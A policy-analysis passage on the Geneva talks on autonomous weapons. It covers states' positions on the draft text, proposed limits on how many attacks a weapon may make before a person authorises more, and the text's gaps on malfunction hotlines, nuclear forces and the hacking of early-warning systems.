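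In September, Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to international law in general, partly because this would include the law on when a state may use force at all. The United States proposed the narrower "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Israel wanted only humanitarian law. The chair later described the adopted requirement in terms close to the American proposal. A text about conduct in armed conflict gives commanders little guidance on whether to fire first in a standoff, a gap that Bangladesh's wording might have helped close.

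Some measures would reduce the risk of escalation as a side effect. A weapon confined to a small area is less likely to cross a border, and one that works for only ten minutes has less time to make a mistake. The most useful would probably be a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make before a person authorises more. If two opposing batteries could each fire only twice without new authorisation, an automatic exchange between them would stop after at most four shots. The chair's September proposal had dropped this limit along with the rest of "scale of operation", and Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked him to restore it.

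France listed some of the matters that the September text leaves for later, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Such a weapon might escalate a conflict by attacking a target that no commander had considered. The text also does not set up a hotline for reporting malfunctions or require that autonomous weapons be kept away from nuclear forces. Governments could agree on such measures separately, perhaps more easily than on a treaty, because both sides in a crisis benefit if they can explain an accident quickly.

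The text does not cover the hacking of early-warning systems. An AI model that blinds a radar or forges a warning does not engage a target and cause loss of life, so it would not count as an autonomous weapon unless it was part of one. The Geneva talks have come closest to the subject in one of the 2019 guiding principles, under which states developing new weapons should consider protecting them against hacking and false data. This principle concerns the security of the weapon itself. States discuss hacking in a different UN forum, in New York, which has produced voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime, though none of them mentions nuclear warning systems.
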